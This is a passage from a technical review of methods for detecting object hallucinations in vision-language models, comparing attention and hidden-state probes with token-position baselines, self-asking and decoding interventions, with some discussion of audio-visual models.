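| | Object is present | Object is absent |
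|---|---|---|
| Image raises the word's probability | "Sofa", from the sofa itself | "Dog", from the blanket |
| Image makes little difference | "Fork", expected after "plate" | "Dog", expected in a living room |

If a detector flags words that the image had little influence on, it will flag the whole bottom row. It catches the dog that came from the language prior but also raises a false alarm about the fork, and it misses the dog that came from the blanket. How well it works depends on how common each case is.

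Some evidence suggests that misreadings are common. In the test on 100 images, the average Δ was 0.211 for correct words and 0.185 for hallucinated ones, so the image supported both almost equally. Wang and colleagues' masking experiment on attention also suggested that many hallucinations depend on ambiguous patches, although it probably overstated their share. Zhao and colleagues' method brought no clear benefit on HallusionBench, where, as they recognise, relying on the picture can produce the error because some pictures are visual illusions.

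On MME, Dong and colleagues found more correct answers where the interaction was higher, which counts against the strongest version of the objection, that influence has nothing to do with accuracy. In HEAL, hallucinated words also had a lower visual share on average. Influence from the image therefore seems to be a weak sign that a word is correct.

Δ might be more useful combined with a score that checks what the image shows. For example, GLSim could give "dog" a low score if the blanket patches match the word poorly, while Δ could help detect a word that fits the scene but came from the text. No study discussed here has tested such a combination. Neither Dong and colleagues nor Qin and colleagues reported how well their interaction terms separate real from hallucinated object mentions, though this would be simple to test on existing captions.

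## Do the detectors use the image or a shortcut?

Many detectors use both the image and a shortcut. On captions, a baseline that uses only how late a word appears does about as well as the best internal scores. On older models, the two main attention scores barely depend on the image. But some internal signals contain information beyond word position, because they still separate real objects from hallucinated ones when position can't help.

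### A detector that never sees the picture

Chen and colleagues at Princeton had six VLMs describe 5,000 COCO images. They scored the first mention of each object with seven detectors that need no training. Two use only the output (the word's probability and the entropy of the distribution), and the other five use hidden states or attention. They used CHAIR to label which mentioned objects were hallucinated.

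The table compares these detectors with a token-position baseline, which scores each word by how many tokens into the caption it appears. If "sofa" is the 8th token and "dog" is the 70th, "dog" gets the higher score, whatever the picture shows. A second version of the baseline divides the position by the length of the caption. The table gives the average AUROC and AUPRC over the six models, and the AUROC for three of them.

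| Detector | Average AUROC | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Average AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word probability | 0.703 | 0.722 | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.410 |
| Entropy | 0.719 | 0.736 | 0.685 | 0.673 | 0.422 |
| Internal Confidence | 0.762 | 0.748 | 0.691 | 0.698 | 0.481 |
| Contextual Lens | 0.732 | 0.823 | 0.674 | 0.539 | 0.434 |
| GLSim | 0.795 | 0.828 | 0.647 | 0.802 | 0.493 |
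| SVAR (attention to the image) | 0.813 | 0.814 | 0.793 | 0.762 | 0.504 |
| PAS (attention to the caption so far) | 0.812 | 0.834 | 0.771 | 0.749 | 0.487 |
| Token position | 0.797 | 0.832 | 0.739 | 0.722 | 0.455 |
| Position divided by caption length | 0.805 | 0.846 | 0.742 | 0.727 | 0.490 |

Five of the seven detectors had a lower average AUROC than the word's position in the caption, and the best detector beat position by only 0.016. Position divided by caption length did slightly better than position alone, but it requires the finished caption, so it can't be used to flag a word while the model is writing.

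The results differ by model, which the averages don't show. On the two LLaVA models and InstructBLIP, which share the same underlying language model, normalised position was the best detector or within 0.004 of the best. On Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4, the best internal score beat position by 0.03 to 0.08. Many of the results for other detectors come from LLaVA-1.5, where position is an unusually strong baseline.

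No single internal score was reliable on every model. GLSim was the best detector on Gemma 4 and the worst on Qwen3-VL. To test whether the captions or the models caused this difference, Chen and colleagues had one VLM score captions that another had written. Contextual Lens did worst with Gemma 4's hidden states and GLSim did worst with Qwen3-VL's, whichever model wrote the caption. Chen and colleagues draw no firm conclusion, but the pattern suggests that these scores depend more on how a model arranges its vectors than on how it writes.

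There are two plausible reasons why position predicts hallucination. A model may infer objects from those it has already mentioned, such as a dog after a sofa and a lamp. It may also describe large, obvious objects first and small ones, which are harder to recognise, later. In the second case, position is a proxy for how hard an object is to see.

### Deleting or replacing the earlier sentences

In LLaVA-1.5-13B, Contextual Lens, GLSim, SVAR and PAS all had a rank correlation of at least 0.70 with position, while Internal Confidence and the two output scores had at most 0.43. A score can correlate with position without depending on it, so Chen and colleagues then edited the captions to test which scores position affects.

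Suppose "dog" appears in the sixth sentence of a caption, after five sentences describing a lamp and a sofa. In the first edit, the researchers delete those five sentences and recompute the score. This moves "dog" near the start, but it also removes the descriptions of the lamp and the sofa. In the second edit, they replace each of those sentences with filler of similar length, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced." This also removes the descriptions, but keeps "dog" at roughly the same position.

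Replacing the earlier sentences lowered the GLSim score about a third as much as deleting them did, so lost content explained about a third of the drop from deletion and position explained the other 67%. Position explained about 20% of the drop for Contextual Lens, 93% for SVAR and 98% for PAS. Contextual Lens therefore responds mostly to the content of the earlier sentences, even though it correlates strongly with position. Internal Confidence did not change, because it is computed only from image positions.

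The large shares for SVAR and PAS are less surprising given how attention is divided among tokens. Suppose a head in LLaVA spreads its attention evenly over 576 image tokens, 24 instruction tokens and the caption so far. After 20 caption tokens, the image gets 576/620, or 93%, and the caption gets 3%. After 100 caption tokens, the image gets 82% and the caption 14%. This head's attention carries no information about the objects, yet both scores would rank mentions exactly by position. The same effect could explain the earlier PAS result that first-layer attention to the image, the instruction and the start marker all detected hallucinations about equally well.

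The output scores moved the other way. Words usually looked more suspicious once the earlier sentences were gone, probably because a word is harder to predict without relevant context. Position affected the internal scores less on Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4 than on LLaVA, although SVAR and PAS still depended on it more than the other internal scores did.

### A grey image in place of the photograph

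To test whether the scores depend on the image, Chen and colleagues kept the original captions and labels but gave the models a plain grey image and recomputed every score. The grey image shows neither the sofa nor the dog, so a score that relies on visual evidence should fall to chance.

On LLaVA-1.5-13B, Internal Confidence and the two output scores fell to chance or below, and Contextual Lens and GLSim ended slightly above it. SVAR and PAS barely changed, so for this model neither score is good evidence of whether the caption matches the picture. Both also changed little on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP. They did depend on the image for some newer models, with SVAR getting worse on Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 and PAS getting worse on InternVL2.

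A detector that falls to chance on grey images may still not check whether each mentioned object is in the photograph. For example, a score that only measures how cluttered the photograph is might do fairly well, because models probably make more mistakes on crowded scenes. It would also fall to chance on grey images, which are all equally empty. Comparing mentions only within the same caption would reveal this shortcut, because the score would be the same for "sofa" and "dog".

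The researchers also used the grey image to sort the hallucinations by source. They gave the model the caption up to the hallucinated word, replaced the photograph with the grey image, and checked whether the model still predicted that word. If it did, they called the error language-based. If it didn't, they called it image-sensitive. The image-sensitive group is mixed, because a grey image is unusual enough to change some predictions even when the photograph didn't cause the error.

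On language-based errors in LLaVA-1.5-13B, all five internal scores beat both output scores, by 0.12 to 0.24 AUPRC. On image-sensitive errors, the output scores matched the best internal score and beat some of the others by up to 0.11. On Qwen3-VL and InternVL2, the output scores beat all five internal scores.

The internal scores may do better on language-based errors partly because the sorting selects for errors that the output scores miss. An error counts as language-based if the model still picks the same word from the text alone. The model probably gave that word a high probability with the photograph too, so a detector that treats high probability as a sign of correctness will miss the error.

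The result for image-sensitive errors matters more to someone choosing a detector. If the model mistakes a rumpled blanket for a dog, for example, these internal scores detect the error little or no better than the probability the model assigned to the word "dog".

### Asking for the small objects first

Position should no longer be useful to a detector if the model describes things in a different order. Chen and colleagues tested this by telling the models to describe the smallest or least obvious elements before the prominent ones. They compared scores only on objects that appeared in both the original and new captions, so that a change in which objects the model mentioned would not distort the result.

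With the new prompt, LLaVA-1.5-13B hallucinated much earlier in its captions. Token position did no better than the output scores, and the two attention scores, SVAR and PAS, fell close to chance. Internal Confidence, Contextual Lens and GLSim did better than either attention score. Both attention scores also performed much worse on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP, with smaller drops on the other three models.

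This test is closer to real use than the grey-image test, because it uses an ordinary picture and task and changes only the instruction. A developer who chose PAS because it scored 0.834 on standard captions could find it nearly useless after rewording a prompt.

### What the scores add to one another

A score that depends partly on position may still contain other information. To test this, Chen and colleagues trained logistic regressions on combinations of scores, using 5,000 other COCO images. They started with position and added the most position-dependent scores first. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-13B, where chance is about 0.23.

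| Scores in the combination | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Token position | 0.51 |
| Adding SVAR and PAS | 0.53 |
| Adding Contextual Lens and GLSim | 0.61 |
| Adding Internal Confidence | 0.66 |
| Adding word probability and entropy | 0.71 |

Adding SVAR and PAS to position barely improved detection, while each of the other groups helped. The full combination had an AUROC of 0.89, 0.06 above position alone. The output scores were the weakest detectors on this model, but adding them to a combination that already included the five internal scores still raised AUPRC by 0.05. Internal and output signals therefore catch partly different errors, which a ranking of single detectors doesn't show.

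The size of each step depends on the order in which the groups are added, because a later group can contribute only what the earlier groups lack. It also depends on the model. On Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, SVAR and PAS added more to position, and the output scores added less.

The study shows that internal scores add information beyond position and the output. It does not show that they add information beyond what the last layer contains, because none of these combinations includes a trained probe on the final representation.

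### A trend that reverses

Position can also mislead researchers about why a detector works. *HaloProbe* shows this for the common claim that hallucinated objects receive less attention than real ones. The table uses invented numbers for 100 correct and 20 hallucinated mentions.

| Part of the caption | Correct mentions | Their average attention to the image | Hallucinated mentions | Their average attention to the image |
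|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80 | 0.30 | 5 | 0.32 |
| Late | 20 | 0.20 | 15 | 0.22 |
| Whole caption | 100 | 0.28 | 20 | 0.245 |

Attention to the image is higher for hallucinated mentions than for correct ones in each half of the caption, but lower overall. This reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, happens because attention to the image falls as the caption grows, and most hallucinations come late.

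If every mention had the average attention of its group, a detector that flagged low attention would look useful on the whole caption, with an AUROC of 0.60. Within each half of the caption, however, it would score every real mention as more likely to be hallucinated than every hallucinated one. A detector that used only position, flagging all late mentions, would have an AUROC of 0.775, counting ties as half.

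*HaloProbe* found this kind of reversal in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions of 5,000 COCO images. It averaged attention to the 20 most attended patches over layers 5 to 18, the same layers as SVAR. At most positions, hallucinated words received at least as much attention as correct ones, but correct words received more on average overall.

Repetition explains why hallucinated words attend more to the image than words for real objects at the same position. Captions tend to mention real objects several times and hallucinated ones only once, and a word attends more to the image at its first mention. At any given position, a larger share of hallucinated words than of real ones are first mentions. Among first mentions at the same position, the difference mostly disappeared. Average attention over these layers therefore seems to carry little information about whether an object is real.

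### Separating the prior from the internal evidence

The detector in *HaloProbe* keeps position and repetition, and uses a small network to estimate g, the probability that a mention is correct, from these caption features alone. A second network estimates another probability of correctness, f, from internal signals and the same caption features. The second network's training data contain equal numbers of correct and hallucinated mentions for each combination of caption features, so those features alone can't predict the label.

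On balanced data, the odds f/(1 − f) measure how much more likely the internal signals are for a correct mention than for a hallucinated one, given the same position and repetition. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the prior odds g/(1 − g), which gives

P(correct) = f·g / [f·g + (1 − f)(1 − g)]

Suppose the internal signals for "dog" look suspicious and f is 0.3. Early in a caption, where g might be 0.95, the result is 0.89 and the detector accepts the word. Late in the caption, where g might be 0.6, the result is 0.39 and the detector flags the word, even though the internal evidence is the same.

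The second network takes as input three measures of output confidence and, for each of LLaVA's 1,024 heads, the mean and entropy of attention to the 20 most attended patches at the current and next steps. Because it needs data from the next step, it can flag a word only after the model has generated it.

The researchers tested each group of features by replacing the others with noise. Position and repetition alone reached an AUROC of 0.817, internal signals alone reached 0.921, and all the features together reached 0.935. The 0.921 doesn't show what internal signals add beyond position and repetition, because attention weights can reveal position, as they did for the head that spread its attention evenly.

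A fairer test balanced the two classes by position in the test data as well, and the second network's AUROC fell from 0.923 to 0.877. Position therefore seems to explain some of the original score, but a strong signal remained, although repetition may still have contributed to it. This is the best evidence in either captioning study that internal signals are more than a shortcut, and it comes from reading each head separately instead of averaging them.

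The same test gives less support to the Bayesian correction. A network trained on ordinary, unbalanced data had almost the same AUROC on the balanced test (0.876) as one trained on balanced data, but its accuracy was lower, at 72.5% compared with 77.6%. Balanced training mainly changed where the cutoff fell and hardly affected how well the network ranked the mentions.

The gain was larger when the researchers reversed the usual pattern by testing hallucinated words from positions 10 to 30 and correct words from positions 110 to 130. The full detector was right 62.3% of the time, compared with 52.7% for a classifier with ordinary training. It was still wrong on more than a third of these words, so it is far from independent of position.

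The researchers also used the detector to clean up captions, either by choosing between candidate continuations or by having GPT-5 delete the flagged objects. Averaged over three set-ups, 19.4% of the resulting captions contained a hallucinated object. Removing the detailed attention features raised this only to 22.0%, but removing position and repetition raised it to 36.1%. So the caption features mattered more for cleaning up captions, even though the internal signals were better at detection. One possible reason is that CHAIR doesn't penalise omissions, so deleting an object mentioned late and only once doesn't worsen the score, even if the object is real. The researchers don't report how many real objects were lost in this comparison.

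### Learning how a benchmark was made

Detectors that work on whole answers can exploit other shortcuts. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examines these in tasks without images, using 22 detection methods and six collections of questions. In four of the six, the prompt contains a correct answer and a hallucinated one, so the model reads answers instead of writing its own. Another language model often wrote the false answers, and a probe may learn how their style differs from that of the true ones.

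To measure the problem, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a baseline that compares answer texts by the words they share, giving more weight to rare words. It does not use the model under test, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, one of the four collections. The baseline does use the reference answer, which no deployed detector would have. Its score shows that the labels can be predicted from the wording, but not that every probe relies on the wording. SAPLMA, an older probe on a single hidden state, scored only 0.54 on the same data.

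In a second, more direct experiment, the researchers trained a probe on the differences between hidden states at four upper layers of Llama-3.3-70B. (They call it DRIFT, but it is unrelated to the detector of that name by Bhatnagar and colleagues.) The probe scored 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers but 0.62 on answers the model wrote itself. The model's own mistakes may also be subtler than the invented ones, which would make the second task harder for any detector. Either way, the score on supplied answers is weak evidence of how the probe would perform in use.

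Both probes scored 0.91 on HaluBench, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu classify as freely generated. They describe the wording baseline as close to chance there, but their results table gives 0.77, so wording may account for part of the probes' success. On RAGTruth, where experts labelled answers that models had written from source documents, the two probes scored 0.47 and 0.46. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also claim that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their table lists one at 0.39 and another at 0.78. The higher-scoring method measures how much hidden states vary across ten sampled answers. The two probes clearly failed on RAGTruth, but the 0.78 result casts doubt on the claim that no method works there.

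The probe also transferred poorly. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained it on one collection and tested it on another, AUROC ranged from 0.31 to 0.73 and was mostly close to 0.5.

All six collections consist of text, so these numbers don't carry over directly to answers about images, but the risk of shortcuts still applies. The probe that He and colleagues trained on neuron correlations may have relied on supplied answers. HALP split its data at random, so its probes were trained and tested on the same six benchmarks.

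### Controls for a convincing study

Chen and colleagues recommend that every new detector face the token-position baseline and a test of its sensitivity to the image. The other results suggest several further controls:

- Report how much the detector adds to position and repetition in a combined classifier. Beating position by 0.01 and adding nothing to it are compatible.
- Compare real and hallucinated mentions at similar positions, and within the same caption, so that neither lateness nor a difficult photograph can produce the score.
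- Keep the caption and replace the photograph, both with a blank image and with a photograph of a similar scene. A similar living room without the sofa is a harder test than a grey rectangle.
- Change the order of description through the prompt, without retuning the detector.
- Have the model write its own answers, and test on a benchmark that played no part in training or in the choice of layers.
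- Train the same kind of probe on the text alone. For a VLM, that means running the model without the image.
- Train an equally well-tuned probe on the final representation, and check whether the earlier signal improves on it.

The last control is the one that bears most directly on whether intermediate signals exceed the final representation, and neither captioning study includes it.

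## Do internal signals add anything to asking the model directly?

Internal signals add only a little on average to asking the model directly. Most studies compare internal scores with the probability that the model gave a word while writing it. A much stronger baseline is to show the model the photograph again and ask, for example, "Is there a dog in this image?" The answer detects hallucinated objects better than most internal scores do. Hidden states help mainly when the model confidently repeats its mistake when asked.

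### Asking again without the caption

Wang and Lai (2026), in *CLOSE*, tested this question on captions by four open VLMs with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each time a caption mentioned a new kind of object, they gave the model only the photograph and the question. They then compared a and b, its scores for "yes" and "no" before the softmax:

p(yes) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If "yes" scores 1 and "no" scores 3, p(yes) is about 0.12, so the model has in effect rejected the dog it just described.

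LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B rejected 44% to 62% of their own hallucinations in this way. The four models rejected only 1% to 9% of the real objects. p(yes) reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95 for LLaVA and Qwen3-VL without any training.

Self-asking is an output signal, but unlike the probability of the original word, it takes another run of the model. The question adds no information about the photograph, and the method reuses the image tokens stored during captioning, so any visual evidence against the dog was already present in that run. The question makes the model compare the word with the image and express the result in two scores that are easy to read, whereas word scores during captioning also depend on grammar and on what usually comes next.

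The caption itself may also mislead the model. *Countering the Over-Reliance Trap* (2026) asked models to name one object in the image without showing them their earlier text. The probability they then gave an object's name detected hallucinations better than the probability they gave it when writing the caption. The paper attributes the difference to the language prior. But when Wang and Lai added the caption so far to their yes/no question, AUROC fell by only 0.006 to 0.027, and the models changed their answer to "yes" for 14% to 24% of the hallucinations they had rejected. Asking the model to judge an object, rather than choose what to write next, seems to matter more than hiding the caption.

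Asking the model directly also helps to explain why hallucinations come late in captions. The model answers without the caption, so p(yes) cannot depend directly on a word's position. Yet a threshold that rejected 35% of all mentions wrongly rejected 5% to 18% of the real objects among the earliest fifth of mentions, and 30% to 50% among the latest fifth. This suggests that models tend to mention objects later in the caption when they are harder to recognise.

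### What the hidden states add

Wang and Lai combined the question with a linear probe on a middle-layer hidden state at the object's name. They ranked each mention by both scores, with a weight of 0.7 for the question and 0.3 for the probe. The table gives the AUROC on captions of 1,000 COCO images and 160 images from AMBER, which covers several hundred kinds of object.

| Model | COCO, probe | COCO, question | COCO, both | AMBER, probe | AMBER, question | AMBER, both |
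|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.873 | 0.896 | 0.919 | 0.867 | 0.936 | 0.942 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.845 | 0.934 | 0.943 | 0.834 | 0.926 | 0.936 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.893 | 0.941 | 0.952 | 0.870 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.890 | 0.949 | 0.961 | 0.893 | 0.939 | 0.951 |

The question beat the probe every time, and the combination added 0.005 to 0.023. Two of the gains on AMBER could be chance.

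The gain is larger than these averages among mentions that the question can't separate because their values of p(yes) are similar. Suppose that 10% of all pairs of a hallucination and a correct mention have similar values, and that the question ranks most of the other pairs correctly. If hidden states raise the AUROC within the similar pairs from 0.6 to 0.8, the overall AUROC rises by only 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

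Wang and Lai grouped LLaVA's object mentions on COCO by p(yes), the model's probability of answering yes when asked whether the object was present. Within these groups, AUROC for detecting hallucinations was 0.50 to 0.77 with the question alone and 0.65 to 0.86 with hidden states. Among objects that the models had affirmed when asked, the probe placed 68% to 82% of the hallucinated ones in the riskiest 35% of mentions, but only 17% to 29% of the real ones.

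The low starting values are partly a result of grouping by p(yes), which removes most of the differences that the question could use. The effect on actual decisions was also small. Across the four models, with the number of rejections held equal, the combination kept 324 real objects in the COCO captions that the question alone would have rejected, but rejected 302 that the question alone would have kept. It therefore let through 22 fewer hallucinations (95% interval 6 to 39). For comparison, Qwen3-VL, one of the four models, had 651 hallucinations.

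### Training the probe without labels

CLOSE trains its probe on guesses from four signals, which it computes from hidden states.

| Signal | Calculation | Sign of hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Image dependence | 1 − cos(state with the photograph, state with a grey image) | Low |
| Novelty | Minus the average cosine with the 10 most similar mentions from other images | High |
| Visual drift | v(state before the caption) − v(state before the word) | High |
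| Hesitation | Entropy of the logit-lens probabilities before the word, divided by the log of the vocabulary size | High |

For visual drift,

v(z) = ‖Bᵀz‖² / ‖z‖²

Here B holds the six main directions in which the photograph's image tokens vary. The value v is the share of a state's squared length in those directions, so it falls as the state moves away from the image tokens.

None of the signals works well on every model. On COCO, visual drift had an AUROC of 0.72 for LLaVA but 0.51 for Qwen3-VL, while novelty had 0.53 for LLaVA and 0.71 for Qwen3-VL. CLOSE therefore ranks all mentions by each signal and adds the ranks. It labels the most suspicious 12.5% as hallucinated and the least suspicious 50% as real, and leaves out the rest. It trains a logistic regression on these labels, then chooses new labels using the regression's scores combined with the original ranks. It repeats this ten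 times.

On Qwen3-VL's COCO mentions, the trained probe had an AUROC of 0.905, compared with 0.783 for the summed ranks. A probe can outperform its training labels if their errors are mostly unrelated to the hidden state, because a linear rule cannot easily fit such errors. Training needs only 100 to 200 unlabelled images, but Wang and Lai also used 1,160 labelled images to choose the layers for each model.

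The best layers for the probe were again near the middle, at about 0.4 to 0.6 of the model's depth. With true labels, linear probes on Qwen3-VL's COCO mentions had an AUROC of 0.898 at layer 4, 0.929 at layer 20 and 0.906 at layer 36, the last. The middle layer's lead over the last was therefore 0.023, in a fairer comparison with the final representation than in most captioning studies. But the probes used the state at the object's name, where the last layer is already predicting the next token. They did not test the last layer's state just before the name, which the model used to choose the name.

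The high score at layer 4 may partly reflect shortcuts. States there cluster by kind of object, so a probe can learn which objects the model often hallucinates. An object's position in the caption may help too. In LLaVA, visual drift worked mainly because it grows as the caption gets longer, and it hardly separated real from hallucinated objects at similar positions. Asking the model directly doesn't use position, so adding position alone might produce some of the gain seen from adding internal signals. The ablations in *CLOSE* do not include that test.

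### From a toaster to a blender

CLOSE acts on its score while the model is writing. In one example, Qwen3-VL described a small black appliance in a kitchen as "possibly a coffee maker or toaster", but the photograph showed neither.

After the model wrote "toaster", CLOSE queried it about whether the image contained one and combined the answer with the probe's score. The risk was above the threshold, so CLOSE deleted the word, restored the model's stored state from just before it, and banned every listed name for a toaster. CLOSE also rejected the model's next two words, "oven" and then "microwave". It accepted the next, "blender", because its list of objects did not include blenders. The coffee maker stayed for the same reason. By the official count, the caption now had no hallucinations, although it still suggested two appliances that weren't there.

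Banned words also reappear with different spellings. After CLOSE rejected a bowl in another kitchen, LLaVA wrote "bowel" and later "bowels". CLOSE catches many such forms with a table of related words, and goes further back in the sentence with each new attempt. After repeated failures, it ends or deletes the sentence. In tests on 400 captions by LLaVA and Qwen3-VL, 5 captions brought back a rejected object with the table on, and 49 did with it off.

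Checking a longer list of objects removes more hallucinations, but the captions also mention fewer real objects. On 500 AMBER images, checking only the benchmark's official objects removed all 159 hallucinations of those objects from Qwen3-VL's captions, but hallucinations of other objects rose from 153 to 210. Checking a list of about 21,000 nouns reduced total hallucinations from 312 to 9, but the captions mentioned 24% fewer real objects.

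### Hallucinations removed and real objects lost

The user chooses what share of mentions CLOSE should reject. The table shows results for 500 COCO images at a mild and a strict setting. The counts leave out some obvious CHAIR mistakes, such as treating the colour "orange" as the fruit or "seated" as a chair.

| Model | Share to reject | Method | Real objects left | Hallucinated objects left | Running time |
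|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | Original captions | 1,232 | 422 | 1.00× |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 20% | Question alone | 1,176 | 204 | 1.14× |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 20% | Question and probe | 1,198 | 177 | 1.18× |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50% | Question alone | 821 | 17 | 1.25× |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50% | Question and probe | 826 | 13 | 1.20× |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | Original captions | 1,212 | 313 | 1.00× |
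| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20% | Question alone | 1,165 | 84 | 1.07× |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20% | Question and probe | 1,173 | 67 | 1.07× |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 35% | Question alone | 1,018 | 21 | 1.08× |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 35% | Question and probe | 1,027 | 14 | 1.07× |

The mild setting seems to be a good trade-off. With the probe, it removed 58% of LLaVA's hallucinations and 79% of Qwen3-VL's, while losing about 3% of the real objects. The strict setting removed about 96% of hallucinations, but LLaVA's captions lost a third of their real objects and Qwen3-VL's lost 15%. Most of the benefit came from asking the model directly. The probe mattered more at the mild setting, where adding it removed more hallucinations and kept more real objects than asking alone.

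The Qwen3-VL results are uncertain because many of the hallucination labels appear to be wrong. Wang and Lai had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 check the 313 supposed hallucinations against the images twice, and it judged the object absent both times in only 58 cases. In 114 others, the caption's word didn't refer to the object. For example, CHAIR counted the "vessel" in "vessel sink" as a boat. When asked under CLOSE whether there is a boat, the model correctly answers "no", and the evaluation counts this as a caught hallucination. Because the label and the question share the same misreading, the AUROC of self-asking on Qwen3-VL is probably too high.

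The full method left 8 of the 58 confirmed hallucinations at the mild setting and none at the strict one. The question alone left 2 at the strict setting, so by this count the hidden states could add almost nothing.

### Using attention to decide when to intervene

A detector can also control generation without asking the model a question. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature*, trained a logistic regression on the shares of each head's attention that went to the image and to the start marker. When they masked an object in the photograph, attention to the start marker rose in some heads and fell in others, so averaging over heads would cancel part of the signal. Their detector reached an AUROC of 0.927 to 0.939 on six model configurations, in the same range as self-asking. Predicting from position and kind of object together reached 0.794. Among mentions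 matched on both, the detector still reached 0.882, which is good evidence of a signal beyond position and kind of object. The researchers did not combine the detector with self-asking.

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HALMES*, used attention to decide when to apply contrastive decoding, a common way to reduce hallucinations. Contrastive decoding runs the model a second time on a distorted input, such as a blurred photograph, and changes the word scores to

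new scores = (1 + α) · original − α · distorted

Contrastive decoding lowers the scores of words that remain likely when the input is distorted. It normally does this at every step, and Hu and colleagues found that it often damages correct captions.

The detector uses the text before the next object, so it can act before the model names it. For each token, it records each head's attention to the image and four averages: attention to the prompt, attention to the caption so far, the ratio of caption to image attention, and how widely attention spreads. A small neural network summarises these numbers over recent tokens. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.913 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.905 for InternVL3.5-8B. Without each head's attention to the image, the scores fell to 0.789 and 0.817.

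HALMES still turned contrastive decoding on for about 70% of steps, but which steps it chose seems to matter. On 100 COCO images, averaged over five contrastive methods, 32.4% of captions had a hallucinated object with HALMES, compared with 36.4% when contrastive decoding was always on and 36.9% when it was on for a random 70% of steps.

The practical benefit is less clear. On 500 COCO images, Qwen3-VL hallucinated in 29.0% to 31.8% of captions with HALMES, depending on the contrastive method. It hallucinated in 30.8% with plain beam search and no correction. Beam search keeps several candidate captions and picks the most probable. On AMBER, HALMES made two of the five methods worse for Qwen3-VL.

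An object's position in the caption may also account for part of the detector's score. Hu and colleagues removed from their data correct objects that came after a caption's first hallucination, so the correct examples come disproportionately from early text. They also found less attention per caption token before hallucinations, whereas PAS treats more total attention to the caption as a sign of hallucination. Both patterns would appear if hallucinations came later, because as a caption grows, its total share of attention rises but the attention per token falls. Hu and colleagues do not report a baseline that uses position alone, which would test this explanation.

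### Access, retraining and thresholds

Self-asking needs only the model's scores for "yes" and "no", not its hidden states or attention weights, so it also works through an API (a remote service for running a model) that returns those scores. *IntroConformal* (2026) makes the same point about a similar score. If the API returns only text, a user can still ask the question and accept the answer. That would catch roughly half of the hallucinations if the model behaved like those in *CLOSE*, but without the scores the user couldn't make the check stricter.

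Thresholds do not transfer between models. To reject the same 35% of mentions, p(yes) needs a threshold of 0.75 for LLaVA and 0.9999 for Qwen3-VL. CLOSE solves this by ranking each mention against earlier ones, which controls how many mentions it rejects but not how many of those rejections are wrong. A model that rarely hallucinates therefore loses more real objects. The 35% setting cut Qwen2.5-VL's hallucinations from 163 to 2, but also cut its real objects from 1,083 to 843.

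Small technical choices can matter as much as the method. With ordinary numerical precision, Qwen3-VL gave 55% of AMBER mentions a p(yes) of exactly 1, so a threshold meant to reject 50% would have rejected 91%. For Qwen3.5-9B, the AUROC of self-asking was about 0.80 with thinking mode on and 0.93 to 0.95 with it off.

Trained detectors also transfer poorly between models. When Hu and colleagues applied a detector trained on InternVL to Qwen3-VL, AUROC fell from 0.913 to 0.800 and the false-alarm rate rose from 13% to 34%. Even updating the same model can require new calibration, according to *IntroConformal*.

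The extra running time is modest by comparison. CLOSE added 7% to 20% on COCO and 14% to 50% on AMBER, where it used more questions per image. The detector in HALMES adds little time to contrastive decoding, which already needs a second run at every step. Yang and colleagues report 1.61 times the running time of ordinary captioning.

Wang and Lai, Hu and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues all tested open models, so their results do not show how much internal signals would add in the largest closed models. Asking a stronger model directly may be so accurate that hidden states have few errors left to correct. But the remaining errors may be mostly confident ones, where hidden states helped most. Outside researchers can measure how accurate direct questioning is on a closed model, but only a developer with access to the internals can measure how much hidden states would add.

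## Do the signals work for video, audio and step-by-step reasoning?

Models that process audio and video, or that reason step by step, also have internal signals related to hallucination, but the evidence that these signals can detect errors is weaker than for image captions. The main detection test on audio and video has a serious design problem, and the most detailed work on reasoning steps uses only text.

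### Hearing what the camera shows

An audio-visual model adds an audio encoder to the usual VLM pipeline. The encoder turns stretches of sound into audio tokens, which join the image tokens in the language model's input. One input can then cause the model to make errors about another. In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) describe a scene with a silent car, a woman walking a silent dog, and the siren of an off-screen ambulance. The model describes engine noise and barking but doesn't mention the siren.

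Sound can also mislead a model about the picture. In one *MAD* (2026) example, a dog runs towards the camera while sheep bleat nearby, and the model answers "yes" when asked whether it saw any sheep. But the picture usually seems to have more influence. *Don't Let the Video Speak* (2026) reports that more video frames led to more audio hallucinations, while adding audio did not make answers about the picture worse. *Exploring Audio Hallucination in Egocentric Video Understanding* (2026) reports that, on first-person videos, models correctly answered 27.3% of questions about foreground sounds and 39.5% of questions about background sounds.

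In ordinary videos, a model can often guess the sound from the picture. Selvakumar and colleagues therefore replaced the soundtrack in half of their 500 test clips with one that didn't match. A second language model scored how well Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's captions described the sound. The captions scored 60% on the original clips and 23% on the altered ones.

The researchers then applied the logit lens to the audio tokens, which decoded to words such as "drill", "engine" and "horse", sometimes in Chinese. Judged by these words, the model recognised 61.4% of the sound content. They conclude that the model represents the sounds but fails to use them in its captions. But the two percentages aren't directly comparable. The 61.4% measures how much of the true sound appears anywhere in a long list of decoded words, which has many chances to match. Scoring the same words against the soundtrack of an unrelated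 clip would show how many matches occur by chance.

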